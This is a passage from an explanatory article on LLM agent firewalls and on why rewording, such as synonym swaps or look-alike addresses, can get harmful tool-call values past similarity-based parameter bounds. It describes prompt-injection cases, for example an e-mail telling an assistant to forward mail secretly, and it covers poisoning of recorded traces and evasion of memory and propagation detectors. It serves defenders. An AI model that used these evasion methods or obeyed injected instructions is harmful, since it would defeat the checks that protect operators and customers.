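# How rewording gets past numeric and semantic parameter limits in LLM agent firewalls, and how to make the limits hold

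## Agent firewalls and the bounds they place on parameters

An agent firewall is a program that allows or blocks each of an AI agent's tool requests before the tool runs. The agent runs on a large language model, which reads instructions and data. When a task requires an action, such as a database query, a payment or an e-mail, the model writes a request in a fixed format and other software carries it out. Some firewalls check only which tool the model requested. Others also check the values in the request, such as the amount of money, the address or the text.

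A value test works only if its result depends on what the value will do when the tool runs. Some tests depend on wording instead, so they can pass a harmful value with familiar phrasing or reject a harmless one with odd phrasing. The most direct measurements of this weakness come from *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026), a single-author preprint that describes a firewall called Praetor and reports the author's own tests of it.

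### Tool calls and injected instructions

A tool call names a function and gives a value for each of its parameters. In an example from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, the call names a refund tool and gives an order number, 12345, and an amount, 450. Each parameter has a declared type. AWS distinguishes text, whole numbers, decimals and true-or-false values, so a rule can do arithmetic on an amount but not on text.

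An online shop might have a support agent that reads customers' tickets. Two of its tools can do real damage: `issue_refund(amount, currency, reason)` pays out money, and `send_email(to, body)` sends a message. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the model might call `issue_refund` with an amount of 35, the currency GBP and the reason "kettle arrived with a cracked lid". The agent software passes the call to the payment system and returns the result to the model as text. This repeats with further calls until the ticket is closed.

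The model receives its instructions and its data in the same form, so anyone who can file a ticket can write sentences in it that look like orders, and the model may follow them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker leaves instructions in something the agent will read instead of talking to the agent directly. Google Cloud gives an e-mail example. Jordan asks an agent to go through the morning's new messages and process what it can. Sasha sends a message telling any assistant that reads it to forward all incoming mail to an outside address and keep quiet about it. Depending on how Jordan's agent works, it may comply. In the shop, the equivalent is a ticket that leads the agent to issue a refund of 4,000 or e-mail other customers' records to a stranger.

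Besides tickets, Dang lists web pages and the results returned by a compromised outside service as routes for an attack. The attacker in this threat model can write to any source the agent reads, but cannot change the agent's standing instructions or the model itself. Bad calls can also happen without an attacker, such as when a model generates a made-up reason for a refund. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026), a general design for policing tool calls, lists accidental misuse first among the things it guards against.

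A firewall therefore treats the model as untrusted and checks its output. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* splits the work between an enforcement point, which intercepts the call, and a decision point, which evaluates the rules. The decision point receives the tool's name, the values and some context, such as earlier calls. It can allow the call, deny it, ask a person for approval, or transform it, for instance by removing a secret from the text. AWS's gateway intercepts the call on its way from the agent to the tool, while Google Cloud's policy engine examines the model's response and removes a forbidden call before the agent receives it. Both check only the calls that pass through them, so calls that an agent makes over a second, unguarded connection to the payment system go unchecked.

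### Four kinds of bound

A parameter bound is any test that a value must pass before the firewall allows the call. Four kinds matter for the shop's agent.

A *numeric interval* accepts a number only between a lower and an upper limit. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* shows a version with only an upper limit, written in Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for access rules: a user named John may process refunds of less than $500. Cedar denies whatever no rule permits, so a $600 refund fails even without a rule against it. A matching prohibition also overrides any permission. The example's stated requirement is "$500 or less", but the rule mistakenly tests for less than 500, and Cedar enforces it as written, so a refund of exactly $500 fails too.

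An *exact list* accepts only the values it contains. For `currency`, the list might contain GBP and EUR. The comparison is literal, so "Euro" fails unless somebody has added it.

Neither of these works for free text, because nobody can list every legitimate reason for a refund, and a reason has no numeric value to compare with a limit. A *similarity bound* instead converts the text into a list of numbers and accepts it if those numbers lie within a fixed distance of a reference point, which usually represents the typical text in that field.

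With a *judged bound*, a language model reads the call and decides whether it is within the limit. In Google Cloud's semantic governance policies, an administrator writes a rule in plain English, such as one that allows only refunds of 80 dollars or less, and a model evaluates each proposed call against that rule, the user's request and the conversation so far. The engine also checks that the call matches what the user wanted, unless the administrator switches this check off. For example, a call that sends an e-mail would fail if the user had asked only for a summary of their calendar. The call goes ahead only if it passes both checks.

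The AWS service also accepts rules in ordinary language. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) explains that the service converts the sentence into Cedar when someone writes the policy, then evaluates the Cedar rule mechanically for each decision. Google Cloud does not translate the sentence, so a model interprets the English afresh at every call. The same sentence about refunds can therefore produce a mechanical bound in AWS and a judged bound in Google Cloud.

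A firewall can also combine these approaches. *Token-Flow Firewall* (2026) first runs a few fixed rules, some of which block a call outright. It then passes the remaining evidence to a small auditing model and sends cases that meet its escalation conditions to a larger one. For example, if the only evidence is a secret close to an outside destination, the fixed rules mark the passage without blocking the call, and the small model decides what should happen.

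### Embeddings and cosine distance

A similarity bound needs a way to measure how far apart two texts are, usually by comparing their embeddings. An embedding is a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that a trained model computes from a text. Training adjusts the model so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Praetor uses a small public model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, whose vectors have 384 numbers each. The information is in the direction of the whole vector relative to others, and no single number has a readable meaning.

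To compare two vectors $a$ and $b$, take the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. Cosine distance is one minus this fraction.

As a two-number example, suppose that "kettle arrived with a cracked lid" has the vector (3, 4) and "the kettle was damaged in the post" has (4, 3). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Each vector has length 5, so the cosine is 24/(5×5) = 0.96 and the distance is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. Doubling the first vector to (6, 8) leaves the distance at 0.04, because cosine distance depends only on direction. The distance is 1 for vectors at right angles and reaches its maximum of 2 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

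The reference point is normally a centroid, the average of the vectors of known texts. A similarity bound is a cone around the centroid's direction. Any text whose vector falls inside the cone passes, even if no one has written it before.

### How Praetor learns its bounds

In the Cedar example, an administrator sets the limit of 500 by hand. Praetor instead derives its limits from recordings of harmless runs and lets the agent repeat anything it did in them. For the customer-service agent in the tests, the recordings were 500 traces (the full sequence of calls in each run) from ToolBench, a public collection of tool-use tasks. Dang used 400 traces to learn the limits and the other 100 to measure how often those limits would block ordinary work.

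For a numeric parameter, Praetor takes the smallest and the largest value in the recordings and adds 5% of slack at each end:

$$[\,\min - 0.05\,|\min|,\ \ \max + 0.05\,|\max|\,]$$

If the shop's harmless refunds ran from 20 to 400, the interval for `amount` is 19 to 420. The slack scales with the value, so it is 1 at the bottom and 20 at the top. The absolute-value bars matter only for negative numbers, where they keep the slack from narrowing the interval.

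For a text parameter, Praetor embeds every recorded value, computes the centroid and measures the cosine distance from each text to it. The radius of the similarity bound is the largest of those distances plus 0.05:

$$R = \max_j d(e_j, \bar{e}) + 0.05$$

Here $e_j$ is the embedding of the $j$-th recorded text, $\bar{e}$ is the centroid and $d$ is cosine distance. Three recorded refund reasons at distances of 0.04, 0.09 and 0.12 give R = 0.17, which corresponds to a cone reaching about 34 degrees from its axis. This time the slack is a fixed amount, so the bound would still accept anything within 0.05 of the centroid even if every recorded reason were word for word the same.

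For a categorical parameter, one that takes its values from a small fixed set, Praetor keeps a list of the values it has recorded and accepts nothing else. If the recorded refunds were in GBP and EUR, it accepts only those two currencies. Praetor also uses exact lists for text parameters with sensitive names, such as file paths, through an override that operators have to maintain.

Praetor has no bounds that a language model judges. At run time, checking an amount takes two comparisons and checking a currency takes one lookup. Checking a refund reason takes longer because the firewall has to embed the new text before it can measure the distance. Embedding adds about 1.6 milliseconds. The median delay per call is 2.2 milliseconds, far less than a language model would need to write a verdict.

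### What one outlier does

The interval and the radius both depend on extreme values. The largest refund in the recordings sets the upper limit, no matter how many ordinary refunds they contain. Suppose the recordings include one unusual but legitimate case of each kind.

| Bound | Before | The outlier | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric interval on `amount` | 19 to 420 | one refund of 2,000 | 19 to 2,100 |
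| Similarity bound on `reason` | R = 0.17 | one reason at distance 0.45 from the new centroid | R = 0.50 |
| Exact list on `currency` | GBP, EUR | one refund in JPY | GBP, EUR, JPY |

The exact list grows only by the value that occurred. The interval also takes in everything in between, so it now accepts a refund of 1,500, although no recorded refund fell between 400 and 2,000. The similarity bound loosens even more because its radius grows in every direction. One odd refund reason, such as a long complaint about a courier's behaviour, widens the cone from about 34 degrees to 60, which admits texts that have nothing to do with couriers.

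The outlier also pulls the centroid towards itself, a little if the field has hundreds of recorded texts and a lot if it has three. Dang simulated an attacker who had obtained part of the harmless traces and found that the true centroid lay on average 0.12 away from the one the attacker could compute. Dang attributes this gap to outliers in the traces the attacker lacked, and adds that it exceeds the radius for 85% of text parameters. That cannot be right for the radius as defined above, which is the largest recorded distance plus 0.05. If every recorded text lies within a certain acute angle of the centroid, the average of any selection of those texts lies within the same angle, so the gap cannot exceed even the largest recorded distance. Perhaps the 85% refers to a radius computed from the smaller set of traces. The 0.12 is best read as a sign that rare texts can move a centroid appreciably,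 not as a margin of safety.

Praetor discards a point in the workflow if the recordings contain fewer than three onward moves from it. This pruning doesn't remove rare parameter values at busy points, so a one-off refund of 2,000 at such a point is kept.

All this assumes that the outliers come from legitimate use. An attacker who can feed the agent inputs while Praetor is recording could widen the bounds or add an address to an exact list. Dang says the firewall does not guarantee protection against such poisoning and advises operators to record in a closed test environment, using prompts they wrote themselves.

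### Bounds along a sequence of calls

Praetor sets separate bounds on a parameter such as `amount` for each step in a graph of the agent's usual behavior. Each node in the graph is a tool together with up to three tools called just before it, and each step leads from one node to the next. Praetor learns a step's bounds only from the values recorded at that step. In the shop, a refund that follows a look at the ticket and a check of the order could have the interval 19 to 420, while a refund at the end of an escalated complaint has a wider one. An outlier therefore distorts only the bounds at its own step.

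A call passes only if its step exists on the map and every value satisfies the bounds for that step. In Dang's example, an agent reads a ticket, writes a summary and then sends an e-mail. An injected instruction to send the e-mail straight after reading the ticket fails whatever the address, because the recordings contain no such step. When a call fails, the session stays where it was, so both an uncompromised agent and an attacker can try again from the same point.

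The map for the customer-service agent has 450 points and 620 steps, and on average only 1.8 of the 15 tools are available from a given point. Only about one step in ten stores a centroid for a similarity bound, and the rest use only intervals and exact lists.

The bounds on parameters add protection beyond the map, at least where an attack can stay on a familiar path. In one experiment, Dang spliced 1,000 data-theft attempts onto harmless openings. The map let through 14 of them, and the bounds on text parameters stopped all 14 by rejecting values such as the attacker's e-mail address. With only 14 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share that would get past the bounds runs from zero to 23.2%. In another test, switching off the similarity check raised the success rate of tool-poisoning attacks, which work through a tampered tool, from 3.0% to 18.5%.

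The main result combines the two. The test used three structured workflows from Agent Security Bench, a public suite of simulated attacks on agents. Attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time against Praetor, 12.8% against Aegis (an earlier firewall), and 79.0% with no firewall.

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a firewall that extracts all the text from a call, however deeply nested, and scans it for 22 patterns that indicate known attacks, such as database injection or access to password files. The firewall then applies policies written in JSON Schema, a standard notation for the permitted form of structured data. It allows low- and medium-risk calls, blocks calls that violate a policy, and holds the rest for up to five minutes for a person to decide. Yuan and colleagues report that Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in their own test suite.

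Dang measured the 12.8% on a different set of attacks, and it provides little evidence about parameter bounds specifically. The benchmark has five families of attack, and about two thirds of the gap between the firewalls comes from one of them, multi-step data theft, where Aegis let 35% through and Praetor none. Those attacks combine calls that look innocent individually, and Aegis judges each call separately, so it has little evidence of an attack. Dang may also have tested a different version of Aegis from the one Yuan and colleagues describe. Dang's preprint says Aegis has a seven-day statistical baseline for spotting anomalies, whereas Yuan and colleagues list learned anomaly detection as future work. Dang ran release 1.2.0, and the feature may have been added after Yuan and colleagues wrote their paper.

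The advantage also depends on how routine the agent's work is. Attacks against Praetor succeeded 8.6% of the time with a travel planner and 12.6% of the time with a research agent, both of which do work that varies more from run to run.

### Two ways for a bound to fail

Evasion occurs when a bound accepts a harmful value, and the evasion rate is the share of tested harmful variants that the bound accepts. This rate describes the bound alone, whereas the attack success rate describes the whole system by counting the attempts in which the harmful action takes place despite all the defences. A value can pass the similarity bound on `reason` and still do no harm because the amount is out of range or the step is not on the map. This is how Dang can report an evasion rate of 18% under synonym substitution but an attack success rate of 2.2%.

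The opposite failure is to block a harmless call. For example, a customer's refund of 450 fails if the interval stops at 420. Dang measures this with the benign task failure rate, the share of harmless tasks that fail because the firewall blocked a call they needed. Two of the 100 held-back traces failed, or 2.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2% to 7.0%. Praetor blocked 12 calls in all, which led to only those two failures. Roughly a third of the blocked calls had values slightly outside the learned bounds, and the others belonged to rare sequences of tools. Yuan and colleagues count wrongly blocked calls instead of failed tasks, so their rate is not comparable with Dang's. Aegis wrongly stopped 6 out of 500 calls, or 1.2%, all of them legitimate database queries that contained an "or" condition.

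When bounds are learned from recordings, adding more recordings reduces the number of wrongly blocked customers but gives an attacker a little more room. An extra harmless trace can raise the upper limit on `amount` or add a currency to the list, but it can never lower the limit or remove a currency. The radius of a similarity bound usually grows too, though it can shrink if the centroid moves to a better place. When Dang increased the recordings to 5,000 traces, the benign task failure rate fell to 0.2% and the attack success rate rose slightly to 2.6%. That is a good trade-off, and it held for an agent with regular behavior and recordings known to be clean.

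### How common parameter limits are in 2026

Most agent products control tools more coarsely than this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems and 26 security plugins as of April 2026, using public documentation. Sixteen of the systems let people set the agent's scope, such as which folders or networks it may reach. Fifteen ask a person for approval while the agent runs, and 14 accept written policies. Those policies typically allow or block a whole tool or resource, such as `issue_refund`. Only three of the 14 systems with policies, and four of the plugins, have rules for a single action or parameter.

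The number with per-parameter limits may be smaller still, since that count combines parameters and actions. Looking at scope settings separately, Wang and colleagues find limits that distinguish between values of one parameter only in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, and a plugin called Intercept. Even two may be an overcount, since one of their own tables classes Gemini CLI's limits as per tool. They find no production system that uses a model to check each call against the user's intent, although one, CrewAI, uses a model as a judge of policy.

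Amazon and Google now offer checks that the survey either predates or leaves out. Its entry for Amazon covers Bedrock Agents, an older service. Policy in AgentCore, which can test the amount in a refund call, became generally available on 3 March 2026 in thirteen AWS regions. Google Cloud now documents a check of each tool call against the user's intent, on by default wherever a customer has set up the policy engine. The survey found no such check in production. The feature still seems new, since Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* labels the commands for creating these rules as beta. Neither company's documentation shows how many customers have turned such limits on.

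These cloud rules are either comparisons that an administrator has approved or verdicts from a model. Praetor, a research prototype of about 670 lines of code, remains the worked-out example of similarity bounds on tool parameters.

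## Why rewording can pass a bound based on similarity

A similarity bound accepts a text if its embedding is close to those of recorded harmless texts. This stops some harmful texts because similar texts often have similar effects when the tool uses them. But a harmful text can also resemble a harmless one, and a small change of wording can then be enough to get it accepted.

### Meaning and effect

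A paraphrase keeps the meaning a human reader would take from a text. A value's effect is what the tool does in the world when it runs with that value. Two values can share a meaning, an effect, both, or neither.

| | Same effect | Different effect |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning to a reader | Refund reasons "kettle arrived with a cracked lid" and "the lid was cracked on arrival" | Addresses `claims@kettle-courier.example` and `claims@kettlecourier.example` |
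| Different meaning | Refund reasons "kettle arrived with a cracked lid" and "customer changed her mind" | E-mail bodies "your refund is on its way" and a list of other customers' orders |

The shop's payment system pays out the amount and files the reason as a note, so both descriptions of the cracked lid lead to the same 35-pound refund. Even the false note that the customer changed her mind doesn't affect the payment, though it makes the shop's records inaccurate.

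The two addresses are the dangerous pair. Suppose the shop sends damage claims to its courier at the hyphenated address. Most people would take the other one for the same address, but mail servers look up the exact domain name. A stranger could own the domain without the hyphen, and a claim sent there would give them the customer's details.

A call can have a different effect from the recorded ones and still be harmless. For example, the agent writes to new customers every day, and their addresses appear in no recording and may not resemble any address that does. Similarity is a poor guide to whether a `to` address is harmful, because a harmful address can also look almost exactly like a recorded one.

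The effect also depends on what happens to the value afterwards. A refund reason has no effect if the payment system only stores it. But if a second agent reads the day's reasons and acts on them, an instruction written in that field can change what the agent does.

Rewording can also pass the bound because embeddings track meaning imperfectly. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited checks that compare two texts by cosine similarity and act on a fixed cutoff. Developers use these checks to test whether a text still means the same thing, but Frias argues that the score mostly reflects how much the wording has changed.

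### The argument, premise by premise

The case against similarity bounds is short:

1. The encoder, which is the model that computes the embeddings, places paraphrases close together.
2. The bound accepts every text within the distance R of the centroid.
3. Some harmful values lie close to harmless ones.
4. So some harmful values pass.

The conclusion depends only on the acceptance rule and on some harmful values being close enough to fall inside R. Paraphrases matter because customers describe the same broken kettle in many ways. R has to be wide enough to accept those descriptions, which lets an attacker vary the wording just as much.

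### How close together paraphrases lie

Encoders are trained to put paraphrases close together, and Dang has some evidence that this works well enough for a firewall. When Dang mixed paraphrases into the harmless test traces at rates of 10% to 50%, the benign task failure rate rose to at most 4.2%. That measure is lenient, because a task can succeed even when the firewall blocks a call.

*PTEB* (2025), however, reports that embedding models score lower when a language model paraphrases the benchmark texts just before the evaluation. This suggests that their usual scores depend partly on shared words. Short sentences seem to be affected in a particular way, because paraphrasing them mostly means swapping synonyms, and each word has a disproportionate effect on the embedding. *PTEB* presents this as a qualitative observation, not a measurement, but it matters here because refund reasons and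 subject lines are short.

Semantic caches give a rough idea of how far apart the embeddings of reworded questions can be. A semantic cache stores a language model's earlier answers and reuses one when a new question's embedding is close enough to an old question's. *TweakLLM* (2025) reports a test on pairs of questions from Quora. With a cutoff at a cosine similarity of 0.97 (a distance of 0.03) and a second model re-checking the matches, the cache found only about a fifth of the answers it could have reused. Most of the matching questions must have been more than 0.03 apart, unless the second model rejected them.

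Frias tested 20 sentences on nine encoder configurations, comparing a full rewrite that kept each sentence's meaning with a small edit that reversed it. The full rewrite moved the embedding further in all 180 comparisons, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. But word overlap (the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both) averaged about 0.06 for the rewrites and 0.72 for the reversals. When Frias held overlap constant, the reversal moved the embedding further in 29 of 36 comparisons.

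So encoders do capture meaning, but in ordinary writing the number of changed words can affect similarity more than meaning does. Light paraphrases stay close to the original but complete rewrites may not, so a defender who wants to admit complete rewrites needs a large R.

### What the radius lets in

The acceptance rule is true by construction, but it leaves one gap in the argument because the bound measures distance from the centroid, not from the nearest harmless text. A harmful value can therefore be close to a harmless one and still fall outside the bound.

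The three recorded refund reasons lie at distances of 0.04, 0.09 and 0.12 from the centroid, which gave R = 0.17. A harmful text that lies 0.04 from the closest of these reasons passes the check, whatever direction the difference takes. This is easier to show with angles, which add more simply than cosine distances. A distance of 0.04 corresponds to just over 16 degrees, so the harmful text is at most about 33 degrees from the centroid, while R corresponds to about 34.

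If the neighbour is the reason at a distance of 0.12, it is about 28 degrees from the centroid. In the worst case for the attacker, the harmful text is then about 45 degrees from the centroid, at a distance of 0.29, and the bound rejects it. If the difference between the two texts points neither towards the centroid nor away from it, the cosines multiply and the distance is 1 − 0.88 × 0.96 ≈ 0.155, so the harmful text passes again.

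A smaller R looks like the obvious remedy. It helps only when the harmful text lies further out than the harmless texts the shop needs to accept. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, state the limit for semantic caches, and it carries over directly. Let $a$ be a harmless text, $b$ a harmful one and $d$ the cosine distance to the centroid $\bar e$:

$$d(b,\bar e) \le d(a,\bar e) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{every } R \text{ that admits } a \text{ also admits } b$$

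No tuning gets round this. The operator can accept both texts or block both.

### How near harmful values come to harmless ones

The argument therefore depends on whether harmful values lie that close. Frias tested a production check that compares a rewritten instruction with its original and raises an alarm when their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. The check raised no alarm on any of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One of the original instructions was "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness". Changing "withhold" to "administer" left the similarity at 0.9608.

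A better cutoff than 0.60, which is very loose, would hardly have helped, because the scores of harmful and faithful rewrites overlapped. The harmful ones scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, and the 15 faithful ones between 0.869 and 0.993. Even when Frias tuned the cutoff on the test data, balanced accuracy stayed below 0.58. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful rewrites caught and the share of faithful ones let through, so guessing gives 0.5.) The check did worst on edits that weakened "must" to "should" or changed a quantity, and both kinds of edit would matter in a refund policy.

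Praetor's radius R is much tighter than that cutoff, but with the same encoder it would still be too loose for the drug example. R is always at least 0.05, its fixed slack, and the reversed instruction is only 0.039 from the original. A bound learned only from the "withhold" sentence would therefore accept the "administer" one. Praetor uses a different encoder, though, so the distance could be larger.

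*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a long sentence about grant funding in which inserting "not" leaves the cosine similarity at 0.98, while a version that differed by two words and stayed affirmative scored 0.96. In *Sentence Smith* (2025), a negated sentence scored at least as close to the original as a true paraphrase did in 29.17% of cases, and a sentence that swapped who did what to whom did so in 20.84%. The paraphrase scored closer in the remaining cases, so the encoders usually distinguished the two. But rewording can pass a similarity bound if even some harmful values lie close to allowed ones, and these rates are more than high enough for that.

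Even without an attacker, about 10% of the cache's matches at a cutoff of 0.70 in the Quora test would have returned an answer to the wrong question.

How much of this is the encoder's fault is less clear. Zhang and colleagues argue that part of the problem lies in the embedding itself. In their notation, X is everything written in the texts, Z is the pair of embeddings, and Y is whether the stored answer is right for the new question. I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one thing tells about another:

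$$I(Y;Z) = I(Y;X) - I(Y;X\mid Z)$$

The last term is the information about Y that remains in the texts once the embeddings are known. If it is above zero, the embeddings have lost something relevant, and no way of comparing them can recover it. The identity does not show how large the loss is. Frias's best encoders seem to keep a good deal of the relevant information, since the two strongest ranked a paraphrase above a reversal between 79% and 90% of the time at equal word overlap. The encoder in the production check did little better than chance on the wider set of matched pairs.

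All of this evidence comes from related uses of embeddings. Frias tested instructions, with ten pairs in each cell of the main experiment and a single annotator, and the caches hold questions. In the closest result on tool parameters, however, Dang's splicing experiment, the text bounds stopped every attack that reached them. The rejected values were evidently far from the recorded ones. An address that differs from the courier's by only a hyphen would be a much harder test.

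### How far synonyms can carry a text

So far the harmful value has stayed the same, but an attacker can also reword it, most simply by swapping words for synonyms. In *MEMSAD*, Gowda (2026) proves a limit on how much synonym swaps can achieve.

MEMSAD protects an agent's long-term memory, which stores notes as embeddings and retrieves those closest to the current query. An attacker who plants a false note wants the agent to retrieve it, so the note has to resemble the queries. MEMSAD therefore compares each new note with past queries and rejects notes that are suspiciously similar. A firewall's bound uses the same mathematics but rejects texts that are too *dissimilar*.

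Let $c_0$ be the original text and $c_k$ the text after $k$ substitutions, and let $E(c)$ be the embedding of $c$, scaled to length one. Gowda's Proposition 13 assumes that one substitution moves the embedding by at most $e$:

$$\lVert E(c_i)-E(c_{i-1})\rVert \le e$$

The straight line from start to finish cannot be longer than the path through all the intermediate texts, which has $k$ steps:

$$\lVert E(c_k)-E(c_0)\rVert \le ke$$

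The score is the cosine with some fixed reference vector $q$, also of length one, and for vectors of length one the cosine is just the dot product. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

$$|q\cdot E(c_k)-q\cdot E(c_0)| = |q\cdot (E(c_k)-E(c_0))| \le ke$$

In MEMSAD, $q$ is a past query, while in a similarity bound it is the centroid scaled to length one. Cosine distance is one minus the score, so it also changes by at most $ke$.

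With three substitutions and $e = 0.01$, the distance changes by at most 3 × 0.01 = 0.03. Praetor's slack is 0.05, so every recorded text starts at least 0.05 inside the radius and is still at least 0.02 inside after the three swaps. The refund reason at 0.12 ends up no further out than 0.15, against an R of 0.17, so the bound still accepts it if the customer writes "smashed" instead of "cracked".

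The limit also constrains the attacker. A harmful text at a distance of 0.19 is 0.02 outside the radius, and two synonym swaps might bring it inside. A text at 0.60 would need at least 43 swaps, and most refund reasons have fewer words than that. Swaps can therefore help only a harmful value that is already near the boundary, and one that starts inside needs no rewording. The weakness is the resemblance between harmful and harmless values, which synonym swaps exploit. This fits Dang's results, where synonym swaps got past the bound 18% of the time and a search that began with distant harmful texts succeeded in only 1.2% of attempts.

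The strength of the proof's guarantee depends on $e$, and 0.01 is very small. For two vectors of length one, the squared distance between them is twice one minus their cosine, so a move of 0.01 leaves the cosine between the old and new embeddings at 0.99995. Changing "withhold" to "administer" moved Frias's embedding by 0.28. Those words are opposites rather than synonyms, and the encoder was different, but the example shows how far a single word can shift a sentence's embedding. With $e = 0.1$, three swaps could in principle change the score by 0.3, and the proposition would no longer guarantee anything useful to either side.

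Gowda's measurements are more reassuring than the theory. The simulated attacker knew the detector's settings and picked swaps from a list of more than 60 synonym pairs. An average of 3.8 to 5.1 swaps per note changed the similarity score by only 0.01 to 0.02. Gowda takes this to be consistent with $e$ of about 0.004. That figure describes the change in the score, though, and the embedding can move a long way without changing its similarity to the reference. Changes in the score can still be added up, so if no swap changes it by more than 0.004, crossing a gap of 0.05 takes at least 13 swaps. Gowda used the same encoder as Praetor, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, but an average over synthetic memory notes doesn't show the most that one swap could change the score of a short refund reason.

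Those small shifts let 80% to 100% of the planted notes evade MEMSAD, and the agent retrieved them no less often. These figures overstate the swaps' effect because the detector already missed many notes from InjecMEM, one of the three attacks. It caught only 20% of them in their original wording and none after the swaps. An extended detector, MEMSAD+, only partly prevents this evasion.

The proposition also doesn't cover longer additions. The poisoned cache entries that Zhang and colleagues studied combine a rewrite of an ordinary question with extra content. The rewrite keeps the embedding close to those of questions other users will ask, and the extra content changes the answer. An e-mail body, unlike an address, has room for such a mixture, so a harmful body that starts far from the harmless ones can still end up close to them.

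### A similarity check tested against what agents do

Most of the work above examines whether a score tracks meaning, but *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) examines whether it tracks effect, and measures the effect separately from the text.

Xiao tested DonkeyRail, a public classifier meant to catch malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent. It compares an agent's reply with the records the agent has read and raises an alarm if the reply copies too much from any of them. Its score combines BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, three overlap measures used to evaluate translations and summaries. They count shared words and phrases, with some allowance for synonyms, and don't use embeddings.

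The experiment used a chain of three e-mail agents. The first received ten older records and a message that gave a ticket number and asked it to acknowledge a meeting. One record contained an unrelated but harmless instruction to add seven to the ticket number, write the result on a separate line, and include the procedure in the reply for the next agent. Each later agent got the previous agent's reply and a new ticket number, so it could not succeed by copying an old result. Xiao counted the first agent's reply as functional if both later agents did the sum correctly, since this showed that the instruction had been passed on.

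Xiao wrote the instruction in 12 framings, each in six forms, including a paraphrase, a reordering of the clauses and an encoded version, for a total of 72 chains per model. With gpt-6-luna, 19 of the 72 first replies were functional. At its default threshold of 0.5, DonkeyRail caught 11 of these and missed eight. One of the eight scored 0.013, and both agents after it still carried out the sum.

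Xiao also collected 192 legitimate replies from the same model, and DonkeyRail flagged 70 of them:

| Task the user had asked for | Replies flagged |
|---|---|
| Ordinary acknowledgement | 0 of 48 |
| Paraphrase of a record | 2 of 48 |
| Word-for-word quotation | 37 of 48 |
| Reuse of a full template | 31 of 48 |

Nearly all the false alarms were on replies to people who had asked for a copy. Only 30 of the 96 quotation and template replies contained the full source, and DonkeyRail flagged all 30. Half of Xiao's tasks involved copying, so the false-alarm rate of 70 out of 192 is not an estimate for an ordinary inbox. A stricter threshold, chosen to raise almost no alarms on a separate set of legitimate replies, still flagged 15 of the 192 and caught only one of the 19 functional replies. The other model, gpt-6.1-sol, never passed the instruction on, so DonkeyRail had nothing to catch, but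 it still flagged 98 of that model's 192 legitimate replies.

On its developers' own data, DonkeyRail's score ranked a positive example above a negative one 99.8% of the time. But the positive labels in that test set matched the presence of a fixed role-play phrase, which none of the gpt-6-luna replies contained. When Xiao compared functional replies with legitimate ones over two rounds of the experiment, the figure fell to 53%, where chance is 50%. Xiao also proves that a score can rank examples perfectly against labels defined by the text and still rank them with any accuracy against behaviour, from perfect to completely reversed.

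Xiao studied texts passed from one agent to another, and Gowda studied texts in stored memory. Neither studied tool parameters. Xiao's detector flags high similarity, so rewording helps an instruction escape by making it look less familiar, whereas a harmful value has to look more familiar to pass a firewall. DonkeyRail's many mistakes in both directions show that similarity is only loosely connected to effect, and this finding carries over to firewalls.

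Xiao's last result applies to any check that uses only the text. Xiao built 64 pairs of cases in which the task, the record and the proposed reply were byte-for-byte identical. Only a policy outside the text differed, allowing the reply in one case and forbidding it in the other. A text-only check must give both cases the same verdict, so it gets 64 of the 128 right. A check that also used the policy got all 128. Both scores follow from how the pairs were built, but the shop has cases like these. E-mailing a customer's order history to an address is right if she asked for it to go there, but a data breach if a stranger requested it in a ticket.

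## What an evasion rate measures

A similarity bound will accept some harmful values, and a defender needs to know how many. Dang's tests of Praetor found evasion rates of 18% for synonym swaps, 1.2% for a search that could query the firewall, and zero for the spliced attacks. These rates for the same firewall differ largely because each test counted something different.

### The fraction and its parts

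Written as a fraction, the evasion rate is:

$$\text{evasion rate} = \frac{\text{harmful variants that the bound accepts}}{\text{harmful variants tested}}$$

Suppose again that a second agent acts on the shop's refund reasons. A tester writes ten reasons that contain harmful instructions for that agent, rewords each one in 50 ways and submits all 500 variants to the bound on `reason`. The bound accepts 90 of them, so the evasion rate is 90/500, or 18%.

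That number can include acceptances that the rewording didn't cause. For example, if the bound already accepted one of the ten reasons in its original wording, and then accepted all 50 rewordings of it, that reason accounts for 50 of the 90 acceptances. The rate for the other nine reasons is then 40 out of 450, or 8.9%.

The acceptances may also cluster. If all 90 are rewordings of just two reasons, the attacker can get two of the ten instructions through. If they are spread evenly, with nine for each reason, the attacker can get all ten through, because each instruction needs only one accepted wording. The rate per variant is 18% either way, but the rate per target is 20% in the first case and 100% in the second.

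Rewording can garble an instruction so badly that the second agent ignores it. Such a variant is no longer harmful, so it belongs in neither the numerator nor the denominator of the evasion rate. Even a harmful variant that passes does damage only if the rest of the firewall allows the call and the second agent obeys.

The rate also depends on how the tester makes the variants. A program that is given each attempt's distance from the centroid will usually find more accepted wordings than one that swaps words at random.

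### Praetor's synonym test

Dang made the 500 variants with TextFooler. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced this program to test text classifiers, typically models that do tasks such as labelling film reviews as positive or negative. To find the most influential words in a review, TextFooler deletes each word in turn and records how much the classifier's confidence in the correct label changes. It then collects up to 50 near-synonyms for the most influential word and drops those that are a different part of speech or change the sentence's embedding too much.

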